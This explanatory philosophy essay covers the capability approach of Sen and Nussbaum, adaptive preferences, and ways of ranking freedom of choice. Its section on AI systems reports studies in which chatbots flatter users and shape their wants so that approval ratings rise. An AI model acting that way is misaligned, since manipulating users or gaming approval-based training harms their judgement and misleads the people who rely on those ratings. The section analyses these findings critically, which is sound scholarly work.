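# Capability lists as protections of human freedom that do not depend on expressed preferences

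## What capabilities are and what is on Nussbaum's list

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go, and how justly a society treats them, by what each person is really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in a lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979). The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later used it to build a partial theory of justice, with a list of ten capabilities that every just society must secure for each person. Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme has drawn on the approach in its Human Development Reports, which compare nations on matters such as health and education as well as national income. The main rival approaches assess people's lives by how satisfied they are or what resources they have.

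A list of capabilities protects people whatever they want, which matters most where something can alter their wants. Suppose the standard for treating people well is that they get what they want. A digital mind (an AI system or other computer-based mind, here one able to influence human wants) could meet that standard by supplying what people want, but it could also meet it without giving them anything, by changing their wants to match the lives they already have.

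The worry is older than computers. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen did not believe that such a person is doing well just because he is happy. (Philosophers call wants that people form or lower in response to restricted options adaptive preferences.)

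### Functionings, capabilities and capability sets

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, reading or taking part in politics. Functionings need not be strenuous, and *The Central Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) counts lying peacefully in the grass as one. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use it.

The standard illustration is the difference between fasting and starving. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, uses the example of Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. In terms of nourishment, his functioning was the same as a famine victim's, but he could have eaten and the victim could not. An official who recorded only calories and body weight would rate the two as equally badly off and miss what was wrong only in the famine victim's case, which was having no option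 to eat.

A capability is a real freedom, which takes more than permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the legal right to vote and whom nobody would stop, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She has the formal freedom to vote but not the capability. The same is true of a woman who lives close to the polling station but risks bodily harm if she goes. Byskov, Kramm and Östlund, in *Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors*, use a strict condition, under which a person has the real freedom to do something when nothing and no one impedes it.

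Opportunities also have to fit together in one life, so Sen speaks of a capability set, meaning all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, from which they choose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision. She could take a job with long hours and a long commute to pay for the family's food, or she could stay at home and give her children the care they need, but she could not do both. If we write a life as a pair of numbers, with 1 in first place when she holds the job and 1 in second place when she cares for the children, her capability set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). A parent with a job near home and short hours has (1, 1) as well. Checking each functioning separately would miss this difference, because both parents can achieve each one.

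### Why equal resources leave people unequally free

Sen argued in 1979 that giving everyone the same resources is not a fair way to distribute them, and that the usual alternatives fail too. He applied several theories to the case of a disabled man who gets less happiness than others from a given income, and less from each extra unit of income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of happiness, will therefore give him less money than other people. The philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, so his theory gives the man neither more nor less because of his disability. Someone who wants to equalise total happiness will give him more, but only while he is less happy than others. Sen then supposes that the man is as happy as everyone else, because he has a jolly disposition or because his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow.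 If he also has the same primary goods as everyone else, none of these theories gives him a claim to help.

If we think the man still has a claim, it must rest on something other than his happiness or his goods. Sen argued that it rests on his inability to move about.

Today the example usually compares two people with the same income, one of whom uses a wheelchair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the wheelchair user is worse off in two ways. She can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has less money for everything else because she has to spend part of her income on the chair. Capability theorists use the term "conversion factor" for anything that governs how much functioning a person can get from a resource, and they sort these factors into personal, social and environmental ones. For example, how much a bicycle increases someone's mobility depends on whether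 she is fit and has learned to ride (personal), whether her society allows women to cycle (social), and whether there are decent roads (environmental).

Physical and social causes of disadvantage are harder to separate than they seem, and how a case is classified affects the remedy. Sen treated the disability case largely as one of physical difference. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies in a note that people in wheelchairs cannot get around for thoroughly social reasons, such as the absence of ramps. She adds that every society already caters to the disabilities of the average person, since nobody builds staircases with steps so high that only giants could climb them. On her view, a government that wants to equalise mobility should look at its buildings as well as its benefit payments.

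Disability is the clearest case, but not the only one. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more food but is more undernourished, because he has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease. Pregnancy, body size, a cold climate and heavy labour also change how much food a person needs to be equally well nourished. Custom affects people's needs too. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what other people wear. Sen applies this to poverty, concluding that the same capability can require a higher income in a richer country.

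The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes a sequence that starts with a person's resources. Conversion factors determine what capability set those resources yield. The person then selects from that set the functionings they actually achieve, which affect how they feel. Feeling happy comes late in the sequence, though it is also a valuable functioning itself. Someone without legs might happen to find a bicycle delightful, but she would still lack transport.

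### Internal capabilities, combined capabilities and the threshold

Some of what a person needs in order to do a thing lies in the person, and some lies outside. Nussbaum uses the term internal capabilities for developed traits and skills, such as being able to read, to reason or to speak in public. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include her skill in sewing, the political skill she has learned, and her new confidence. A combined capability is an internal capability together with outer conditions that allow its use. When Sen or Nussbaum writes simply of a person's "capabilities", combined capabilities are what they mean. (The phrase "basic capabilities" is less settled. Sen used it in 1979 for elementary abilities such as moving about and meeting one's nutritional needs, whereas Nussbaum uses it for the innate faculties that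 make later training possible.)

The distinction is useful because a society can fail to develop people's abilities or fail to let people use them. Many governments educate people well enough to speak about politics but punish them for doing so. Those citizens have the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one. Immigrants without legal rights may also be able to take part in politics but have no opportunity to do so. In other cases, criticizing the government is legal and safe, but a person never learned to think critically or speak in public. Nussbaum admits that the line is not sharp, since people mostly acquire a skill by using it and may lose it if they never get the chance to use it.

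Nussbaum's political goal is for everyone to get above a threshold level of combined capability. She writes that a society falls short of being fully just, however rich it is, if it does not guarantee all ten central capabilities to all its citizens at an appropriate threshold. The threshold applies to each person separately, so a high average does not excuse leaving some people below it. It also applies to each capability separately, so a government that neglects one to promote the others still fails its citizens. People who need more help to reach the threshold should get more help.

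### The ten central capabilities

The list below is shortened from Nussbaum's 2003 text, with an illustration added to each item. She phrases nearly every item as "being able to" do or be something.

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length. A woman who dies in childbirth because the nearest clinic is a day's walk away did not have this capability.
2. Bodily health: having good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter. A pregnant woman needs more food than the same woman did a year earlier, so an unchanged ration may leave her short.
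3. Bodily integrity: moving freely from place to place, being safe from assault (including sexual assault and domestic violence), and having opportunities for sexual satisfaction and choice in reproduction. A wife lacks it where the law lets her husband force sex on her without penalty.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using the mind in a way that an adequate education has cultivated, with freedom of expression and of religious exercise, and being able to have pleasure and avoid pain that does no good. A girl has it if she learns to read and write and may then publish a poem that mocks the government.
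5. Emotions: loving, grieving, and feeling longing, gratitude and justified anger, without fear and anxiety blighting one's emotional development. A child who grows up in dread of a violent parent may never fully gain it.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's own life. Someone raised in a faith has it if she can examine that faith and then keep it or leave it.
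7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, with concern for them and the ability to imagine their situation; and also having the social bases of self-respect, as someone whose worth is equal to anyone else's. An employer who turns away applicants of a low caste attacks the second part.
8. Other species: living with concern for, and in relation to, animals, plants and the world of nature. For a family in a crowded city this may come down to whether there is a park or a wood within reach.
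9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation. A girl whose housework fills every hour outside school goes without it.
10. Control over one's environment: politically, taking part effectively in the choices that govern one's life; materially, holding property and seeking work on an equal basis with others, with freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. A widow has the material part if she can own land on the same terms as a man.

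Nussbaum keeps the wording general so that each nation can specify the details. A right to free speech that suits Germany, for example, might be too restrictive in the United States. She also calls the list open to revision and has revised it. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, notes that the items in earlier versions were more specific, with the awkward result that a person who lacked one of the senses could count as incapable of full flourishing.

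On this view, governments owe people capabilities rather than functionings. Nussbaum sees a huge moral difference between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the second lets people choose how to live. She makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to attend school because their capabilities as adults depend on it. She also makes an exception for respect, which she holds no government may make optional. A government would do so if it gave every citizen a penny, then treated with respect those who paid it back and humiliated those who kept it.

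Sen shares much of this view but does not endorse a fixed list. He has mainly tried to show that capabilities are the right basis for comparing how well people live. He therefore offers a way to evaluate lives and societies without setting a threshold, and he leaves the choice of capabilities to public reasoning. Nussbaum offers a partial theory of justice, which derives from human dignity the minimum that any society owes to each person. She needs a definite list because nobody can judge whether a society has met the minimum without knowing what it contains. In some respects she attempts less than Sen, because she does not try to give a full assessment of the quality of life in a society. Crocker once compared the capabilities Sen had mentioned with Nussbaum's list and counted 12 in common, 13 found only in Nussbaum and 1 found only in Sen. He later came to think the comparison was misleading,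 because Nussbaum prescribes her items for everyone, while Sen's are illustrations of what people may have reason to value.

### Capabilities and human rights

Much of Nussbaum's list resembles a declaration of rights, and Nussbaum (2007), in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities*, calls her version "a species of a human rights approach". The idea of capabilities adds an account of what each right is a right to. People who agree that there is a right to shelter may disagree about whether it is a right to a sum of money, a certain level of well-being, or an opportunity. The Carnegie Council's *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (2000) shows why the choice matters. If the right is to resources, a government can fulfill it by giving a woman money to build a house, but this does little for her if she is too ill to build, or if custom or law lets her male relatives take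 the money.

Nussbaum holds that a government has secured a right to someone only when that person has the matching capability. Women in many nations have a nominal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house. They do not yet have the right in the sense relevant to judging whether their society is just. They may still have a moral claim to it, so Nussbaum keeps the word "right", which conveys that people have an urgent claim regardless of what the world around them has done.

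To meet the test, governments must do more than avoid interfering. Nussbaum contrasts the United States Constitution, which mostly lists things the state may not do ("Congress shall make no law..."), with the Indian Constitution, which typically states what citizens shall have. She prefers the Indian wording, which courts and lawyers have usually read as covering obstacles created by private persons as well as by the state. She also approves of the amendments that guarantee women a third of the seats on India's village councils. Nussbaum argues that every right, including free speech, has material and social preconditions. She therefore rejects the distinction lawyers often draw between civil and political rights and economic and social ones, which assumes that only the latter need public money and effort.

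Sen agrees that many human rights are rights to capabilities, but he doesn't think all of them are. For him, freedom has an opportunity aspect (what a person can achieve) and a process aspect (how things come about), and capabilities cover only opportunity. He imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities then order her to go out, they violate her freedom even though she does what she had already chosen. Sen's second example is medical care. Women tend to live longer than men when given equal care, so a planner who cared only about an equal capability for long life might give women less treatment for the same illness. Sen thinks this can be ruled out as unfair in its process. The right to a fair trial also concerns process, because it holds whatever verdict a fair trial would have reached.

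### Expressed preference, satisfaction and informed desire

"What people want" can mean several things, and a protection that holds against one of them may fail against another. An expressed preference is what a person says they want or shows they want by choosing, approving or rating, such as a vote, a purchase or a high rating for a chatbot's answer. Satisfaction is the contentment a person feels with how things are.

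Sen points out that people can learn to be happy without something they still value. People also often choose things for reasons other than their own good, such as the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great aunt. Sen says economists who define a person's welfare by what the person chooses have confused choosing with benefiting.

Another difficulty with relying on desires is that people tend to desire what they can hope to get. Those whom society has treated badly may lack the courage to want what others confidently want, and their silence may reflect fear of disappointment rather than indifference. Sen accepts that desires are evidence of what people value, but they are poor evidence where it is most needed, because they understate what the worst-off people value.

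Informed desire is what people want when they are informed, respected as equals and free from intimidation. Sen comes close to this idea when he contrasts the strength of a person's desires with what the person would value on "serious and fearless reflection". Suppose a visitor asks a woman, in front of her husband's family, whether she would like to vote. She says no, and that is her expressed preference. She may also be quite content with her life. Her informed desire is what she would want if she knew what the village council decides, if the people around her treated her as an equal, and if nobody would punish her for her answer. She might still not want to vote, but to find out, the visitor would have to bring about those conditions and ask again. To learn whether she has the capability to vote, the visitor would instead have to find out what would happen if she set off for the polling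 station.

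## Testing whether a protection can be met by changing what people want

To test whether a protection depends on what people want, we can suppose that their wants change while their options stay the same. If a protection that was unmet now counts as met, whoever owes it to them can meet it by changing their wants, without giving them any new options.

In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, no one can vote on local rules, which bothers 40 of them but not the other 60. The council could give all 100 a vote, which we can assume would satisfy the 40, or it could run a campaign that persuades the 40 not to care.

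| | Residents satisfied | Residents able to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 0 |
| After giving all 100 a vote | 100 | 100 |
| After persuading the 40 not to care | 100 | 0 |

If the council's duty is to keep residents satisfied, the two policies are equally good, and it should choose the campaign if that is even slightly cheaper. If its duty is to secure the capability to vote, the campaign achieves nothing. The 60 residents who never minded have no complaint under the first duty, but under the second they do, because they lack the capability just as much as the other 40.

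Let O be people's options and W their wants, and let S(O, W) equal 1 if a standard counts as met and 0 if it does not. The standard fails the test if, for some options O and wants W and W′, S(O, W) = 0 but S(O, W′) = 1. A standard that depends only on O cannot fail this test, because changing W does not change S.

"Options" here means combined capabilities, which include people's own skills and confidence. If the campaign worked by convincing residents that they were too stupid to vote, it would have damaged an internal capability as well as changed a want, and the damage would count as a loss under a capability standard.

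Wants can also grow while options stay the same. Suppose a newspaper persuades the 60 to care about voting. The number of satisfied residents falls from 60 to zero, though nobody has lost any options. A council judged only on satisfaction now has a reason to close the newspaper.

A standard can pass the test without being a good one. A town's promise to give every resident a brass button would pass, and so would a promise of equal incomes. Sen rejected equal incomes for a different reason, which is that people need different amounts of money to do the same things.

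### Berlin's correction and Elster's fox

In the first version of his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling a person's desires. He corrected this in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), because under that definition people can become freer by getting rid of desires, and a tyrant can free his subjects by conditioning them not to want what he denies them. Berlin accepted that such people might be contented, but not that they were free. He therefore redefined liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's possible choices, including choices the person has no wish to make.

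The correction is about what liberty is and does not show that liberty matters more than contentment. A council that cares only about contentment could accept Berlin's definition and still run its campaign.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster asked why justice should consist in satisfying people's wants when the options people have can shape those wants. The title comes from the fable of the fox who wants some grapes, cannot reach them and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, explains that Elster calls a desire adaptive only if the person wanted something, could not get it, and then stopped wanting it through a process they neither chose nor noticed. He treats several other changes separately, including learning from experience, deliberately training one's own character, and having one's desires manipulated by someone else.

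This makes Elster's category too narrow for the test. The 40 residents whom the council talks out of caring would not have adaptive preferences in his sense, because the council set out to manipulate them. Their case and the fox's count the same under the test, because in both the wants changed while the options stayed the same.

Elster also proposed measuring a person's freedom, other things being equal, by the number and importance of the things she wants to do, is free to do, and is free not to do. Removing a want for something out of reach doesn't increase this measure, so the council's campaign would not raise it. But the measure still fails the test, because a ruler could raise it by teaching people to want whatever he already allows.

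### Contentment among people who go without

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, was more concerned with people who, unlike Elster's fox, had never wanted what they lacked. Observers had often remarked that a typical Indian rural woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replied that the women's not thinking in terms of personal welfare is what keeps an unequal household going, because inequalities "often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived". He did not think these women were foolish, since low hopes spare a person disappointment, but low hopes do not make an underfed woman any better nourished.

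Sen used population figures to show deprivation that people had not voiced. India in the 1980s had about 93 women for every 100 men, partly because families gave girls and women less food and medical care. If India had had the average African ratio of women to men, it would have had about 30 million more women.

A health survey allows a more direct comparison of what people said with how they lived. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried it out near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, and Lal and Seal reported it in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Nussbaum, taking her figures from Sen, writes that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet widows were typically worse off than most people in health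 and nutrition.

The gap is enormous but limited as evidence. The claim that the widows were actually less healthy rests on what is known about Indian widows in general, not on medical examinations of the people interviewed. Some of the widows may also have felt ill but thought it improper to tell an interviewer. Either way, an official who assigned doctors based on the answers would have sent them to the widowers.

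Low expectations can also make people's situation worse. Sen described the household as a bargain between people who all gain from cooperating but must still divide the gains. The less a woman values her own well-being, the worse her share is likely to be. A smaller share may mean less education and less paid work, which weaken her position the next time the family divides the gains. Something similar would probably happen in the town, because once the campaign had succeeded, nobody would be left to press for the vote the next year.

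### Vasanti, Jayamma and the women of Andhra Pradesh

Nussbaum bases her case on women she met in India, who had adapted to their circumstances to different degrees. Vasanti, discussed above, stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She always thought the abuse was painful and bad, but she regarded it as part of a woman's lot and lacked the idea that she had a right not to suffer it. She later left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

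Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that denied women promotion and paid them less than men for heavier work. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not complain about either arrangement and, according to Nussbaum, did not think either was wrong.

Nussbaum also met severely undernourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in a village without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme raised their awareness, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum reports that their discontent had "gone way up". A satisfaction survey taken after the programme began but before the water arrived would therefore have made the programme look harmful, much as it would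 have done with the newspaper in the town.

Nussbaum uses cases like these to argue against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that society should choose by adding them up. Several of her arguments are closely related but prove different things.

The argument from adaptation rests on Sen's point that people tend to want what they can hope to get, which makes contentment poor evidence that they have what they need. But a contented person may lack nothing, and some adjustments are good. Nussbaum gave up her childhood wish to be the best opera singer in the world, and most short people who dream of basketball stardom give that up too. Like the fox with the grapes, they stop wanting what they can't get, and they are usually better off for it. Nussbaum says that explaining why Jayamma's case is different requires a view about what people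 have a right to. The argument shows that desires alone can't settle what people are entitled to, but it leaves open what should be on the list.

Nussbaum takes the institutional argument partly from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Laws and institutions help to shape people's preferences, so those preferences alone cannot justify the laws. Sunstein's evidence includes the endowment effect, in which people value the same item more when selling it than when buying it. If votes work the same way, residents who have them would demand a lot to give them up, while residents without them would offer little to get them. The strength of the town's preference for voting would then partly reflect the existing rules. Existing preferences are therefore not a neutral basis for choosing a constitution. This does not show that the preferences are bad, since just laws shape people too.

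Nussbaum's argument from intrinsic worth is meant to answer welfarists who might respond to both arguments by promising a better way to measure desire. Following Sen, she holds that even a survey that always found people wanting food, liberty and justice would give the wrong reason for providing them. Being unable to get enough nourishment matters in itself, not because the person minds. Making people reliably content with a very low standard of living would not settle whether they were being treated well.

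This argument supports the test most directly, but it is also the least likely to persuade an opponent, because anyone who thinks that only satisfaction matters will deny it. Its force depends on whether we think the town's residents are still missing something after the campaign.

### Correcting preferences before counting them

Few defenders of preference standards want to count every preference as it stands. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the manifest preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice.

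This is a big improvement, because a campaign of lies could change what the 40 residents want but not what they would want if they knew the truth. Nussbaum questions the last of Harsanyi's conditions, the right state of mind. Vasanti was terrified and Jayamma had got used to inequality, and neither state seems to help a person choose rationally. But if the correction has to remove fear, hierarchy and a low sense of one's own worth, then Harsanyi is relying on ideas about how people ought to live, which he had hoped to derive from preferences.

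The philosopher Richard Brandt tried harder to keep values out. He proposed "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person reflects repeatedly on the available facts, uninfluenced by prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Brandt thought it would remove, for example, an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people get such aversions from their culture and not from experience of such marriages. Nussbaum points out that a child untouched by culture might also have no aversion to cruelty and no concern for the poor. The therapy would therefore remove too much if it removed everything people learn from others, and someone would have to judge which parts are bad for it to remove only those.

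So corrected preferences do better on the test than raw ones, but how much better depends on the conditions. If those conditions include education, equal standing and freedom from intimidation, the standard already has several of the central capabilities inside it. If they include only facts and logic, an upbringing that teaches girls to want little may survive the correction quite well. (Nussbaum still gives informed desire a supporting role in justifying her list.)

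### Do people still prefer what they have stopped hoping for?

The philosopher H. E. Baber thinks that critics such as Nussbaum have misread these women. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, separates desire, understood as a felt urge or craving, from preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due thought and with the relevant information. A person can prefer something without yearning for it. Baber writes out Jayamma's preferences in order:

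1. a better job, with no outrage or frustration;
2. her current lousy job, with no outrage or frustration;
3. her current lousy job, with outrage and frustration.

Jayamma believes, with good reason, that she cannot have the first, so she settles for the second. Her calm is a sensible response to a bad situation. Likewise, a woman who stays with an abusive husband may be choosing abuse over homelessness, which is not evidence that she would choose it over a safe home. Baber argues that if well-being consists in getting what one prefers, these women are clearly badly off, because there is much they would prefer and cannot get.

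Baber also objects that Nussbaum is guessing when she writes that Jayamma seemed to lack the concept of herself as a person with rights. The objection is fair, and some of Nussbaum's own evidence fits Baber's account. Nussbaum says that women learn to want things like clean water and property rights within a few weeks. People who come to want something that quickly may have preferred it all along and only needed to hear that they could get it.

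Other evidence fits less well, because the videos seem to have given viewers more than information. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who made videos for a women's organisation in Ahmedabad, said that seeing women like themselves do something brave gave viewers the confidence to try. Nussbaum adds that videos can also teach women to submit to violence, and that we would not say that those women had discovered a true preference.

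The result of the test under Baber's standard depends on whether the campaign changed what the residents prefer. Suppose the council's campaign has succeeded and someone now offers the 40 residents a vote. If they would take it, the campaign removed only their frustration. They still prefer having the vote, so something is missing by both Baber's standard and the capability standard. But if they would refuse the vote even after careful thought and with all the facts, they no longer prefer it. Nothing is then wrong by Baber's standard, while by a capability standard something is still missing because they cannot vote.

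Baber accepts that preferences of this deeper kind exist but thinks they are less common than many writers suggest. That may well be true of poor women coping with few options, but it is much less reassuring when a persuader aims to change what people would choose.

In the ranking above, a bad job without frustration is better than the same job with it, a point that Baber brings out and capability theorists can easily overlook. If the residents really cannot have the vote, helping them to stop minding does them some good, but the council cannot claim to have given them what it owed.

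In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that a preference is not discredited just because it is adaptive. When an adaptive preference does seem suspect, he thinks we should look for some other fault in it. The examples of the opera singer and the basketball player support his view. Nussbaum also agrees with him up to a point, since she made the same complaint about Elster.

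If Dorsey is right, it is a problem for theories that discount preferences merely because they are adaptive, but not for a capability standard, which applies however a preference arose. The council owes the residents a vote whether they stopped caring because of a campaign, because they had lived their whole lives without a vote, or because they thought hard about local politics and found it dull. In the last case, there may be nothing wrong with the preference, and residents who have the vote can act on that preference by staying at home.

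### AI systems that shape the wants they serve

In most of the cases so far, poverty and custom shaped people's wants slowly and nobody planned the result, but there were exceptions. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that men wanted women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience, and that they used the whole force of education to get them. AI systems can have an incentive to change what people want even when nobody intends them to. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers. Those answers also influence users, so training can favour answers that bring users round to approving.

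Two recent studies found that people approved of conversations that seemed bad for their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the model that gave them more, and were more willing to use it again. The experiments do not show how long these effects last.

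In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to value judgements that were not really their own, or getting them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more frequent when people talked about relationships and lifestyle, and they became more common over time. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations that carried more of this risk. The study measured the risk in the conversations and did not follow users afterwards, but the ratings make it hard to treat approval as a sign that a conversation has served someone well.

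Researchers had criticised the theory behind such training before these results appeared. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) called the dominant approach to aligning AI with human values "preferentist". On this approach, people act, at least approximately, to satisfy their preferences, and an AI system should satisfy those preferences too. A common model in the field makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the choice's expected utility to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

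Let β be 1, and suppose a resident of the town can either petition for the vote, with utility 2, or stay at home, with utility 0. The model predicts that she will petition with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If an AI system then persuades her that staying at home is better, so that the utility of petitioning falls to −2, the probability drops to about 12%. Someone who fits the model to her behaviour will correctly infer that she now prefers to stay at home, and an AI system that aims to satisfy her preferences will help her do so. The formula does not represent whether she can vote or who changed her mind.

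Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected that such methods treat preferences as static, complete and independent of context and social life. When a person's preferences change, it becomes unclear what alignment with her means. They also argued that expected utility theory gives no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable, since it only describes how to pursue the preferences one has. They proposed that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. Whether this passes the test depends on the standards, and a standard that a good assistant leaves its users pleased would fail.

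In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including with whoever is trying to learn those preferences. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told the proportion of patients who survive than when told the proportion who die. An AI system that asks users what they want therefore influences their answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how AI affects the way people's preferences develop over time. They want that development to be coherent, endorsed by people on reflection, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering.

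The proposal is conceptual and includes no new data about users. Some of its criteria share the original problem, since a skilful enough system could change what people endorse on reflection, just as it could change what they want, while keeping their values coherent. The proposal therefore relies heavily on its ban on manipulation and its requirement to empower people. Kanwal and Tran do not object to all preference shaping, and point out that moral education and campaigns against smoking do it openly. The test also allows a health service to persuade people to stop smoking, but if the service promised them a clinic, making them content without one does not fulfil that promise.

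Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, comes closer to Sen's and Nussbaum's conclusion. She warns that in an economy where AI can do most valuable intellectual work, a system could become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". What people choose and buy would then be weak evidence that their lives were going well. Ruan proposes to measure a system's value by how much difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, with thresholds below which gains elsewhere cannot make up for a loss. By that measure, an AI system that talked the 40 residents out of caring would have provided none of the capabilities the town lacked, however highly they rated it. Ruan offers no formula for adding up capabilities and leaves their measurement to later work.

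## Counting options without preferences, and why counting is not enough

A capability standard applies regardless of what people want, but someone has to decide which capabilities belong on the list. Anyone who distrusts that decision might try to do without a list. A government or a digital mind could instead count the options people have and never let the number fall. The town council described above could not raise this count by persuading residents not to care about voting, and nobody would have to say that voting matters more than anything else.

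### Three axioms that leave only counting

Economists use the term opportunity set for the options open to a person, of which she can take one. A capability set is an opportunity set whose options are combinations of functionings. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank such sets by how much freedom of choice they offer, using no information about preferences. Below, A ≻ B means that set A offers more freedom than set B, A ∼ B means that they offer the same amount, and A ⪰ B means that A offers at least as much as B. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms:

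1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ∼ {y} for all options x and y. A person with one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ⪰ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ⪰ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change which offers more freedom.

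Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three. (A ranking is transitive if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C imply A ⪰ C.) Under that one ranking, A ⪰ B exactly when A contains at least as many options as B. They themselves called this principle "naive".

Ways of getting to work illustrate why this result follows. By indifference, {blue car} ∼ {train}. Independence lets us add a red car to both sides, so {red car, blue car} ∼ {red car, train}. Pairs with no option in common are also equal. Since {red car} ∼ {bicycle}, adding a train to both gives {red car, train} ∼ {train, bicycle}, and by transitivity the two cars offer as much freedom as the train and the bicycle. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. For sets of different sizes, strict monotonicity gives {red car, blue car} ≻ {red car}, and adding a train to both gives {red car,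 blue car, train} ≻ {red car, train}. Since sets of the same size are equal, any three options offer more freedom than any two.

### Red cars, trains and terrible options

Most of us would say that a commuter with a red car gains more freedom from a train than from a blue car. The independence axiom conflicts with this judgment. Adding a red car to a train gives her a new way to travel, but adding it to a blue car nearly duplicates what she has. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, quotes Pattanaik and Xu conceding that the axiom does not account for how similar the options are.

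The count also depends on how finely someone describes the options. If each colour counts as a separate option, a dealer who starts selling a car model in 50 colours instead of one adds 49 options to the town, many more than a new railway would.

Sen objected that Pattanaik and Xu's rule ignores how good the options are. It assigns equal freedom to someone choosing among three options she considers terrible and someone choosing among three she considers good, which Sen thought absurd. He made the same point with single options, arguing that someone who may walk home but not hop on one leg has more freedom than someone who may hop but not walk.

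The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two more reasons not to equate capability with a number of options. The first is that options differ in significance, as the option to buy a tenth brand of washing powder does from the option to vote. A ruler judged by the number of options people have could therefore abolish the vote, introduce ten new brands of washing powder and be credited with a net gain of nine options. The encyclopedia also cites Sen's view that eradicating malaria from an area increases the capability of the people who live there, although it doesn't give them more options, since they can no longer choose to live in a malarial area.

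Sen concluded that we can't judge how much freedom people have without considering what they prefer. But if we use only a person's present preferences, each set of options is worth as much as her favourite option in it. By this measure, she loses no freedom when someone takes away all the others. A system that could change her preferences could then make any option her favourite and remove the rest without reducing her measured freedom.

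### Counting what a reasonable person might want

The political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden had offered a way around this in *Evaluating Choice* (1982). They judged options by the preferences a reasonable person might have in someone's position, whether or not that person actually has them. An option is significant in a set if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. If no reasonable person cares about the colour of a car, adding a blue car to a red one does not increase freedom. Adding a train does, because a reasonable person might hate driving.

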